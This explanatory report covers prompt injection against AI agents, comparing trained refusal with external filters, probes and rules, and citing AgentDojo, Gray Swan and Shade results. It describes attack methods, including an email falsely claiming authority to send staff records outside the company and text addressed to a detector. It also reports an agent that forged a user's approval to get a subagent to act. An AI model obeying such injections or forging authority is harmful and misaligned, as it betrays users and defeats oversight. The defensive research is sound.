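# Rejecting unauthorised commands to AI agents: refusal by the model, enforcement by the system, and repeated, disguised or impersonated attempts

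## How agents receive commands they should not obey, and two ways to turn them away

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that can search a mailbox, send a message, run code or move money. Its output can therefore cause actions, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text for someone to read. The agent chooses its actions after reading text from many sources, including the company that built it, the person using it, and the web pages, files and emails it encounters while working. Only some of these sources have the authority to give it commands. Prompt injection is text that makes an agent act on a command from someone without that authority.

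Developers have two broad ways to stop an agent from obeying an unauthorised command. In model-level refusal, the model reads the command and declines it because of its training. In system-level rejection, software around the model blocks an input or an action, whatever the model decided. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, treat this as an authorisation problem, because an agent that obeys such a command can leak a record or make a bank transfer, whereas a chatbot would produce bad text.

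### The loop and the roles

A language model by itself only continues text. A program makes it an agent by running it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program combines the user's request and standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The program carries out any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls before the model produces a message for the user and the turn ends.

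The surrounding program, not the model, accesses the mailbox and the file system, so other software could always intervene between the model's request and its effect. The prompt also keeps growing. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a sentence from a web page read at the third step is still there at the thirtieth, unless the program has condensed the conversation to save space.

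Every message in the prompt carries a role that marks where it came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, ranks these roles by authority. The document's own root rules come first, followed by system messages from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, the user's messages, and default guidelines that context can override. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages come last, with "No Authority". The model may use them as information but should ignore any instructions inside them unless someone higher up has delegated authority, for example by telling the agent to follow the steps on a company wiki page. OpenAI has since reorganised the document. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged, though manipulation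 by third parties now has its own entry in the list of risks.

The ranking draws a trust boundary between sources allowed to command the agent and sources it may only read. But the model receives text from both kinds of source as a single continuous stream of tokens (words or pieces of words), with tags marking the role of each stretch, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes. Ordinary programs have separate inputs for separate kinds of data, but in agents, trusted prompts and untrusted tool results share one memory, as *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out in a survey of 78 papers. The application attaches the tags, so they are normally correct about which channel a text came through, but they don't enforce the boundary. Whether a command inside a tool result has any effect depends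 on what the model has learned to do with such tags.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to write something else. Warning the model that the text might contain such tricks did not help. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison proposed calling this prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He saw it as a security problem because companies were building products that combined their own instructions with text from strangers. Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to anyone who mentioned remote work, and people soon got it to promise to overthrow the president.

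Those strangers typed their commands straight into the system, which is direct injection. In indirect injection, the command is in content the agent reads while working for somebody else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced this attack in *Not what you've signed up for* and tried it on Bing's chat feature, code-completion tools and their own GPT-4 applications. The attacker needs no access to the victim's system. Text on a web page could steer Bing's sidebar even when the text was invisible to human visitors, and email is an obvious way to deliver a command to an assistant that reads mail.

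Some cases have features of both kinds. Greshake and colleagues described users who copy text from an attacker's site and paste it into the chat, so that the attacker's command arrives under the user's role. The *Model Spec* gives an example in which a pasted article ends with a request to search the user's mailbox and forward the results. OpenAI wants the model to do the task the user described, point out the stray request, and send nothing unless the user confirms it.

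Jailbreaks and injection share some techniques, but in a jailbreak the user tries to get around the model's training to obtain content its makers have forbidden, such as instructions for building a weapon. With injection, the requested action may be ordinary. Forwarding a spreadsheet is fine if the user asked for it but a data breach if a stranger did, so a model or filter that looks only for harmful content will miss the attack.

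Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing prompt injection with jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his test, which counts an attack as injection only if trusted and untrusted text have been joined together. Usage still varies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks, which Willison considered a mistake. Ye and colleagues take a middle position and count a jailbreak as injection only when the user's text imitates a more privileged role. Anyone comparing published results has to check which kind of attack each study tested, because a model that reliably refuses to give weapon recipes may still obey an injected command to forward a user's email.

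### Why the SQL remedy does not carry over

Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. A carelessly written website builds its command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database reveal or delete its contents. Parameterised queries prevent this by having the developer send the command with a placeholder and pass the visitor's text separately. The database engine works out the structure of the command before it handles the text, so it treats the text only as a value, whatever it contains.

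In 2022 Willison hoped for the same arrangement in language models, with one slot for the instruction and another for the data. A reader, Niel Thiart, told him that one OpenAI model already had those two slots. Injection through the data slot still worked. Within days of coining the name, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he had added a note to the original post calling the two-slot remedy extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

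This is because the model receives the contents of both slots as a single stream of tokens. SQL has a formal grammar, and the database has a parser that uses it to tell a command from a value. A language model has no such parser. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that "there is only ever 'next token'". Narisetty and colleagues add that training pushes the model to follow instructions wherever they appear, which is most of what makes it useful.

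David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and compares it instead to the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with special privileges can be tricked into using them for someone who has none. Conventional programs with this flaw can be fixed, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of such attacks.

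This argument shows only that the architecture provides no guarantee. Experiments are needed to measure how often a well-trained model will obey a planted command. Narisetty and colleagues make clear that they are claiming only the lack of a guarantee, and they acknowledge that defences inside the model sometimes hold. They conclude that the separation must be enforced outside the model, which follows for anyone who needs a guarantee. A developer who can accept a small failure rate may reasonably reject that conclusion, and the dispute is then about how small the rate is and how it changes when the attacker keeps trying.

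### One inbox and two kinds of gate

Suppose a company gives an employee an email assistant that can read the mailbox, look up staff records and send mail. The employee asks it to summarise the inbox. One message looks like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, and its sender writes that the assistant is authorised to collect staff records and send them to an outside address.

Outside security researchers used a very similar attack against ChatGPT and reported it to OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) includes the email they used, which hid its claim of authorisation among plausible office chores. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for research into the day's mail about new employees. The assistant in the example has all three parts of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure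 to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside.

In the loop, the user's request leads to a tool call that fetches the messages. The program appends them to the prompt, including the sender's claim, and queries the model again. The model should then output a summary. If it instead outputs a tool call to look up staff records, and then another to send them to the outsider, the attack is succeeding. A gate is anything that can stop the attack along the way, such as the trained model, a filter, a rule or a person who has to press "confirm".

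With model-level refusal, the model itself decides whether to obey, in the same step that would otherwise have produced the tool call. It can use the full context, including that the user wanted a summary, that the sender has no special authority, and that summarising an inbox doesn't require staff records. A good human assistant would use this information too. But the context also includes the sender's words, and the claim of authorisation is meant to sway the same judgement that is supposed to reject it. A failure is hard to notice, because the model emits a well-formed tool call that looks just like one the user had asked for, and the user may still get a decent summary. OpenAI says that most attacks of this type that it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the agent refuses, but it gives no figures.

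System-level rejection could take the form of a rule in the mail tool that staff records may not be sent to any address outside the company. Ordinary code checks the rule after the model asks to send an email and before anything leaves. The code receives the recipient, the attachment and perhaps a record of each piece of data's source (its provenance). It cannot receive the sender's claim of authorisation, so the sender's persuasiveness has no effect on the check.

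The sender still has some indirect influence, because a persuaded model may choose a tool call that the rule doesn't cover. For example, Bolin mentions that the sandbox in Codex, which restricts access to files and the network, applies only to the command-line tool that Codex provides, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. A rule also can't prevent harm that needs no forbidden action. If the sender only wants the summary to contain a lie, the model never has to call the mail tool. Rules can also block legitimate actions. The user may need to send payroll records to an outside accountant, but the code would block the email regardless of the reason.

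ChatGPT uses both methods, backing up its refusal training with a mechanism called Safe Url that checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. If so, the software either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and prompts the agent to find another way to finish the task.

A filter that screens incoming mail before the agent reads it is hard to classify. It operates at the system level, but recognising the restructuring email as an attack takes some understanding of language, so developers often build the filter from another language model. The sender's words are then again part of the input to the model that makes the decision. Willison's 2022 post gives an example from Marco Buono in which the attack text included a line addressed to the detector, and the detector then reported that no injection had taken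 place. Such a filter may also have less context than the agent. OpenAI compares the filter's task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and reports that filters do not usually catch fully developed attacks.

If the first email fails, an attacker can send the command again, reworded or not, and a gate that keeps no record of earlier attempts will assess each one afresh. The attacker can disguise the command in a form the gate may not recognise, such as an encoding, an image or bland business prose. The attacker can also make the text look as if it came from someone with authority, such as the user or the developer, or even from the model's own reasoning.

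### How researchers measure a gate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can be calculated in two ways. Suppose a researcher sends ten different malicious emails to the assistant above and one of them extracts the records. The success rate is 10% if the researcher counts attacks, but 100% if they count test scenarios, because the attacker succeeded in the only scenario. Both are legitimate, but the second depends heavily on the attempt budget, *k*, which is the number of tries the attacker gets against one scenario.

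An attack success rate also doesn't measure false alarms, which are legitimate inputs or actions that a gate blocks. For example, an assistant that refused to send any mail would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless.

Much of the evidence comes from one test environment, AgentDojo. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated workplaces with working tools and invented data: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a set of user tasks (97 in all) and a smaller set of attacker goals, and every user task meets every attacker goal from the same workplace:

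| Workplace | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The attacker's text appears where a third party could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated environment to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. The environment has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations of user task and attacker goal.

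AgentDojo has three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met. When the researchers try several attacks on a case, they sometimes count the attack as successful if any one of them works, which is the scenario meaning of attack success rate. AgentDojo doesn't measure false alarms separately, but a gate that blocks too much will lower benign utility.

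In the original 2024 tests, every model completed less than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best-performing agents. Adding a separate detector reduced that to 8%. The models are long out of date, but the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack, which still affects how to read such figures. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this was because weak models often accepted the planted command but failed to carry it out. A low success rate can therefore mean either that the agent refused the command or that it wasn't capable enough to complete it.

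Any such figure also depends on who was attacking. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack when it fails. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular list of attacks, and designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks against each new defence. Narisetty and colleagues observe that researchers have instead mostly reported results against its fixed set of injections. A low figure from such a test is better evidence that a defence stops those injections than that it would stop an attacker who has studied it.

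### Five views on where the decision belongs

Researchers and companies disagree about which gate should carry the weight, and their positions fall roughly into five.

- The model should decide: developers should train it on an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources by authority, until it declines commands from the wrong source by itself.
- A separate filter should decide, by examining incoming text and rejecting attacks before the agent acts on them.
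- Rules outside the model should decide, ideally through a reference monitor, a small tamper-resistant component that checks every action against a policy.
- Some bad commands will get past any gate, so the effort should go into containment, which means limiting what the agent can reach or do.
- The problem is judgement about context, because a useful agent often has to act on what it reads, such as a configuration file or the steps on that company wiki page, and a strict separation of commands from data would stop it from doing its job.

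## The view that the model should be trained to refuse

Two runs of the email assistant could end in the same tool call, which emails the staff records to an outside accountant. In one, the employee asked for this because the accountant does the payroll. In the other, the request came from a stranger who had broken into the accountant's mailbox. A rule that checks only the tool call can't distinguish these cases, and a filter that checks only the incoming email can't access what the employee asked for. The model can access both the email and the employee's request, and people who want the model to decide think this is the main reason it should.

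Training the model to refuse can also cover harms that rules about tool calls miss, such as the planted lie in a summary. Because the training is part of the model, a small company that builds an agent with that model gets some protection without writing a policy for every tool.

This view assumes that training can make a model rarely obey unauthorised commands without making it ignore commands it should follow. Researchers have tried several ways to do this.

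### Marking the text and ranking its sources

The easiest method changes the prompt and leaves the model as it is. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft called it spotlighting in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). The application transforms an untrusted document before the model reads it, then uses the system message to explain the transformation and tell the model not to obey any instructions in the transformed text. The mildest version puts delimiters around the document, but an attacker who learns the delimiters can forge them. A stronger version puts a special character between all the words, so that every part of the document is marked. The strongest encodes the whole document, which only capable models can decode reliably. On the GPT models the team tested, the attack success rate fell from over 50% to under 2%.

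Spotlighting still relies on the model respecting the mark, which ordinary models have had little training to do. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI argued that models gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions. To address this, they built training data that teaches models to rank system, user and tool text in that order.

The researchers used two kinds of training data, because a model that ignored every low-ranked command would be useless. For commands that fit with higher-ranked ones, they took a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into parts (write a poem, use Spanish, use 20 lines) and scattered the parts across the ranks. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For commands that conflicted with higher-ranked ones, they trained it to answer as if it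 had never seen the lower-ranked command. For simplicity, they treated every instruction in tool results and web pages as one to ignore.

The researchers tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it became more resistant to attacks, even types absent from its training data. It also refused some harmless requests designed to resemble attacks. These false alarms suggest that the model had partly learned to react to whether a request looked like an attack, as well as to who was speaking.

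### Separate channels and preference pairs

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), short for structured queries, comes closest to the two-slot arrangement that Willison had hoped for in 2022. It combines ordinary software with a specially trained model. The software puts the instruction and the data into separate sections, divided by reserved tokens, and deletes any copy of those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. The researchers trained the model on examples in which the data section sometimes contained a second instruction, and the correct response always answered only the instruction section.

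The deletion step guarantees only that the markers are in the right place. Whether the model follows them still depends on its training, and attacks built by automated search got through StruQ much more often than handwritten ones did.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) suspected that StruQ's training signal was too weak, because it raises the probability of the right response but never explicitly penalises the wrong one. Their method, *SecAlign*, does both through preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt.

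The pairs need no human labelling. Suppose one item in an ordinary training set asks whether a product review is positive, and another asks for the three primary colours. A program pastes the second request into the text of the review:

| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt (x) | Instruction: decide whether the review is positive. Data: the review, with a request for the primary colours at the end |
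| Good response (g) | "Positive" |
| Bad response (b) | "Red, yellow and blue" |

Training starts from two identical copies of the model. One stays frozen and the other changes. Write p for the probability that the changing copy gives to a response and q for the probability from the frozen copy. The quantity that training tries to make small is:

L = −log σ( β · [ log( p(g|x) / q(g|x) ) − log( p(b|x) / q(b|x) ) ] )

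Training lowers L by making the good response more likely than it was at the start and the bad one less likely, and by widening the gap between these two changes. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may drift from its frozen copy. At the start p equals q, so both logarithms are zero and L is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the good response twice as likely and the bad one a hundred times less likely, L falls to about 0.46. L keeps falling as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so the bad response always keeps some probability.

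Chen and colleagues reported success rates below 10% for a range of attacks, including some much more sophisticated than those in the training data. The models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and the tasks were short text-processing tasks that didn't involve tools. In 2025 the group worked with Meta to apply an improved version of the method to a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Attacks generated during training

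SecAlign's pairs are fixed before training begins, so the model trains on only a few known types of injection. The large developers now generate new attacks as training proceeds. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes OpenAI's version, which it uses for the agent in its web browser. A language model acting as the attacker writes an injection for a page or an email. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker uses to revise its attempt. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for attacks that work. OpenAI then trains the browser agent against the successful attacks and repeats the search on the new version.

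Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, placing injections in simulated web content and rewarding Claude for declining to follow them. This approach can find weaknesses that no researcher would have thought of. It can also leave Claude vulnerable to attacks that the attacking model does not try, and a developer learns about those only when a better attacker uses them.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

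The best published figures for the training view come from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents. It built its Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes the benchmark's 28 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. The attacker wants something harmful and irreversible, such as a leak of private data or an unintended payment. The benchmark's makers chose 1,130 competition attacks that had worked well across several models.

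The results give the probability that an attacker finds a working attack within a given number of attempts. For Opus 5, this was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. With 15 attempts, the probability was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol had a 3.1% chance of success, which is higher than the chance with 15 attempts against Opus 5.

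The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, so their result measures the model itself. The other models ran through their public interfaces, which may have included safeguards that could only have helped them. Anthropic excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from the comparison because competitors attacked that model directly when producing the test material.

In September Gray Swan enlarged the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports the new figures:

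| Model | July, 1 attempt | July, within 15 | September, 1 attempt | September, within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | not given | not given |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | not yet released | not yet released | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Best model from another developer | not given | 16.5% | not given | 9.2% |

Fable 5.1 has the lowest rates, and its remaining failures were mostly in the scenarios where it operated a computer through the screen. The rate for Opus 5 was 2.0% in July and more than doubled in the September version. The set-up had also changed a little, because in September software could pass a request that looked like a cybersecurity or biology risk to an older Claude model. Even so, the July rate measured how Opus 5 did against one collection of attacks, which other people had written with other models in mind, and was not a fixed property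 of the model. This makes it a static test, though a hard one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, rates that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The budget model Haiku 5.5, released in October, was still less resistant on the Gray Swan benchmark than the larger models in its family, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). The September table is already a generation old, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out in November with a system card that Mowshowitz (2026) reviews at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

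TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by an automated attacker. For indirect attacks, the average failure rates were 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The order was reversed on the Gray Swan benchmark in July, where Luna was the weakest at 43.9% within 15 attempts. Since the two tests rank these three sibling models differently, a small difference between rival companies' models on one of the tests deserves little weight.

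None of these injection figures comes with a count of legitimate commands that the model wrongly ignored. The omission matters because the main argument for letting the model decide is that it can refuse unauthorised commands without blocking legitimate ones.

### The browser result

The July card also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. This attracted a good deal of attention, including an article in The Decoder titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. According to the article, the result holds only when a feature called auto mode is switched on.

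Auto mode is system-level rejection. It combines probes, which inspect tool results for injected commands before the model acts on them, with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls on the way out. Anthropic tested each model with and without it, and the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded was as follows (all models had extended thinking enabled):

| Model | Model alone | With auto mode |
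|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The left-hand column is good evidence for training, because the number of scenarios in which Opus failed dropped from 81 to 11 in one generation. The right-hand column is hardly evidence for it, because Mythos 5 failed in more than half of the scenarios by itself but, like Opus 5, in none with auto mode. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%.

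Older figures show the same pattern. In Anthropic's tests of its Chrome extension, 8.0% of attack attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone, and 1.4% succeeded with improved safeguards.

### A low probability without a bound

The main objection to relying on training is that it makes the model less likely to obey an unauthorised command but sets no upper limit on the probability that remains. SecAlign's formula, for example, reduces the average loss over the prompts in the training set. It doesn't constrain the model's response to a prompt outside that set, and an attacker can search for such prompts.

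Opus 5 is a more recent example. The day after its release, Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling it "our least prompt injectable model yet". The September card includes tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The existing version succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts, and at least once in all 40 scenarios.

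Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, with some justification. Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's details and risks detection with every attempt. The Opus 5 figures also include requests that software had passed to the weaker Opus 4.8, although attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself too. Even so, a developer who had read only the earlier figure would have had no reason to expect the later one.

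The most encouraging result for training comes from the same experiment. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 of the stronger attacker's requests directly and obeyed none of them. The attack success rate for the product as a whole was still 56.87%, because a classifier meant to prevent cybersecurity misuse sent about 64% of the requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which accounted for every successful attack. The requests that the classifier let through to Fable 5.1 may have been easier to resist than the rest.

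Defenders of training can accept all this and reply that they never needed a bound, because a low probability of obeying an attack may be enough if other layers exist. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, holds that prevention is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. For example, if a model obeys one attack in 27, roughly the rate for Opus 5 alone in the browser test, and a separate check misses one in 20, then only one in 540 gets past both.

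That calculation assumes the two layers fail independently, and an incident inside Anthropic suggests how they can. Fable 5.1 told a subagent, a second agent working under it, to post a code review. The subagent refused because the command came from another agent and not from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent with an instruction written in the user's name, claiming approval that the user had never given in those terms. The forged instruction got past the trained refusal, but auto mode, a different kind of check, blocked the command.

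The layers help less against a determined attacker. With probes on, the stronger Shade's success rate against Opus 5 fell from 90.93% of attempts to 18.21%, but it still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Repeated attempts also help against older models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack's success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63% with 100.

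The acceptable success rate for attacks also depends on whether they succeed independently of one another. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. The agents may all run on the same model, in which case an email that works on one will probably work on most of them. A success rate of 0.1% per attempt could therefore mean many more than one victim in that thousand.

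## The view that a separate filter should reject bad inputs

If one email can hijack every agent that runs on the same model, it makes sense for a separate filter to check the email too. A developer can put the same filter in front of any model, including one rented from another company. When a new attack appears, the developer can add examples of it to the filter's training data, or make the filter stricter, without retraining the agent.

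How quickly a filter can be updated depends on its type. Someone can add a phrase to a blocklist within hours, but blocklists catch little. In *PIDS-Bench*, by Shire and Kim (2026), a set of keyword and pattern rules caught only 3.5% of attacks. Trained filters take longer to change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff spent several weeks updating one classifier: they rewrote its rules, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained it.

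### Text classifiers and hosted services

Most filters, including Meta's Prompt Guard, Protect AI's detector and PIGuard, are small language models trained to tell attacks from harmless text. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the last of these, and *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) describes an earlier version. The filter receives a piece of text, such as the body of an email, and returns either a verdict or a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the text is to be an attack. Software then blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. The filter keeps no record of earlier texts and receives no information about what the agent does next.

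These filters are fast. PIGuard took about 15 milliseconds per text in Li and Liu's tests, while GPT-4o, a large general model given the same job, took almost eight seconds. Hosted services such as Google's Model Armor and Lakera Guard screen the developer's text on another company's servers. Lakera Guard took about 0.7 seconds.

A filter that receives only the text also lacks information about the agent. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, point out that a security agent may have good reason to analyse the same injected command that a travel-planning agent should never follow.

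### Probes inside the model

A probe reads the agent's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) took the activations at one layer, just before the agent began its reply. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the agent has just read an injection.

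The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe that reads them adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) contrasts this with having another language model process the full text. Anthropic runs such probes on tool results in many of its products. A company that rents a model usually can't run them, because it has no access to the activations.

Kale and Vishwanath found that a probe can get an excellent test score without learning much about injections. The usual test compares moments just after an injection with other moments in the same attacked runs. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable points and make the tool results longer. A simple formula that used only seven numbers about position and length, and nothing from the model, scored between 0.91 and 0.98. (The score is the chance of ranking a random attack above a random harmless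 case, so guessing would give 0.5.)

They then compared each attack with the same point in the same task without the injection. Across six open models, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless cases. Adding such cases to the training data, along with harmless notices formatted like attacks, reduced this to 17%. In applications absent from the training data, false alarms stayed low, but the share of attacks caught varied a lot between models.

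### Letting the text try to hijack a model

Two other designs detect bad inputs by their effect on a model. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) asks a second model to repeat a random seven-character key and ignore the document that follows. If the key is missing from the output, the document has probably diverted the model, so DataSentinel labels the document contaminated.

An ordinary model makes a poor detector because it sometimes resists the injection and repeats the key. Liu and colleagues therefore train the detection model to be easier to hijack, in a game between a simulated attacker and a trainer. Write K(x) for the detection model's loss on repeating the key after reading document x, which is low when it repeats the key correctly. Write A(x) for the main model's loss on the attacker's task, which is low when it does what the attacker wants. The two sides take turns:

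- The attacker looks for a contaminated document c that makes K(c) + α·A(c) as small as possible, so that the attack works on the main model and the key still appears.
- The trainer adjusts the detection model to make β·K(d) − K(c) as small as possible, where d is a clean document, so that the key appears after clean documents and disappears after contaminated ones.

The constants α and β set the balance between the two aims on each side. In tests on seven text tasks, such as summarising and spam detection, DataSentinel raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of attacks of any type. It is less effective when the attacker wants a different answer to the same kind of task. For example, a spam message worded to look legitimate doesn't give the spam checker a new command, so there may be nothing to divert the detection model.

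*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent itself twice. The normal run uses the user's request. The masked run keeps the tool results but replaces the request with a neutral instruction to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. Harmless content should lead to no tool calls in the masked run. If a tool call in the normal run closely resembles one from the masked run, it probably came from the tool results and not from the user. MELON then stops the agent before the call takes effect.

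MELON compares two calls by turning a description of each into a vector, and counts them as a match if the vectors' similarity is above 0.8. It also stores calls from earlier masked steps, because the normal run may finish the user's task before starting on the attacker's. With the restructuring email, a hijacked assistant would try to send staff records to the outsider in both runs, so MELON could catch the attack without checking whether the sender's claim of authorisation was true.

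On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate of four fixed attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 80% to 68%, and the second run roughly doubled the cost. MELON stopped nine of the 97 harmless tasks, all of which asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. Zhu and colleagues count such requests as real security risks, but a user who wants an agent to work through an online to-do list would probably call these stops false alarms.

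About 73% of 66 attacks that got past MELON on three models needed no tool call, for example because the attacker only wanted the agent to talk the user into an expensive purchase. MELON compares only tool calls, so it would also miss a lie planted in a summary.

### What happens after an alarm

The simplest response is to block the text, but the user then loses any legitimate part of the email too. DataFilter, a tool that Copty and colleagues used for comparison, instead strips the injected text and uses the user's request to decide what to keep. In Anthropic's browser extension, an alarm changes how Claude behaves. Other systems ask the user to confirm, as ChatGPT sometimes does before sending information to a third party, or pass the text to a slower, more accurate check.

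A filter can also pass a flagged request to a weaker model instead of rejecting it. Claude Fable 5 launched with this arrangement on 9 June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Separate classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities into a competing model). Opus 4.8 answered those requests, and the user was told about the switch. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions and that an answer from Opus was far better for the user than a refusal.

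Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too strict so that it could release the model sooner, and at first they blocked almost all biology questions. In Anthropic's tests, the August update reduced biology-related switches to the fallback model, by then Opus 5, by about 85%.

Soon after the launch, a hacker called Pliny the Liberator said he had jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied, in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, that the classifiers run separately from the model, so persuading the model not to refuse doesn't switch them off. This is a good argument for separate filters in general, but Fable's classifiers detect dangerous topics, so they would miss an injected command to forward a spreadsheet. Switching to a weaker model can also make injection easier, as it did in the Shade test of Fable 5.1.

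### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent reads a million documents, 100 of which contain an attack, and a filter detects 95% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless documents. The filter catches 95 attacks and flags 9,999 harmless documents, which is about 105 false alarms for each attack caught.

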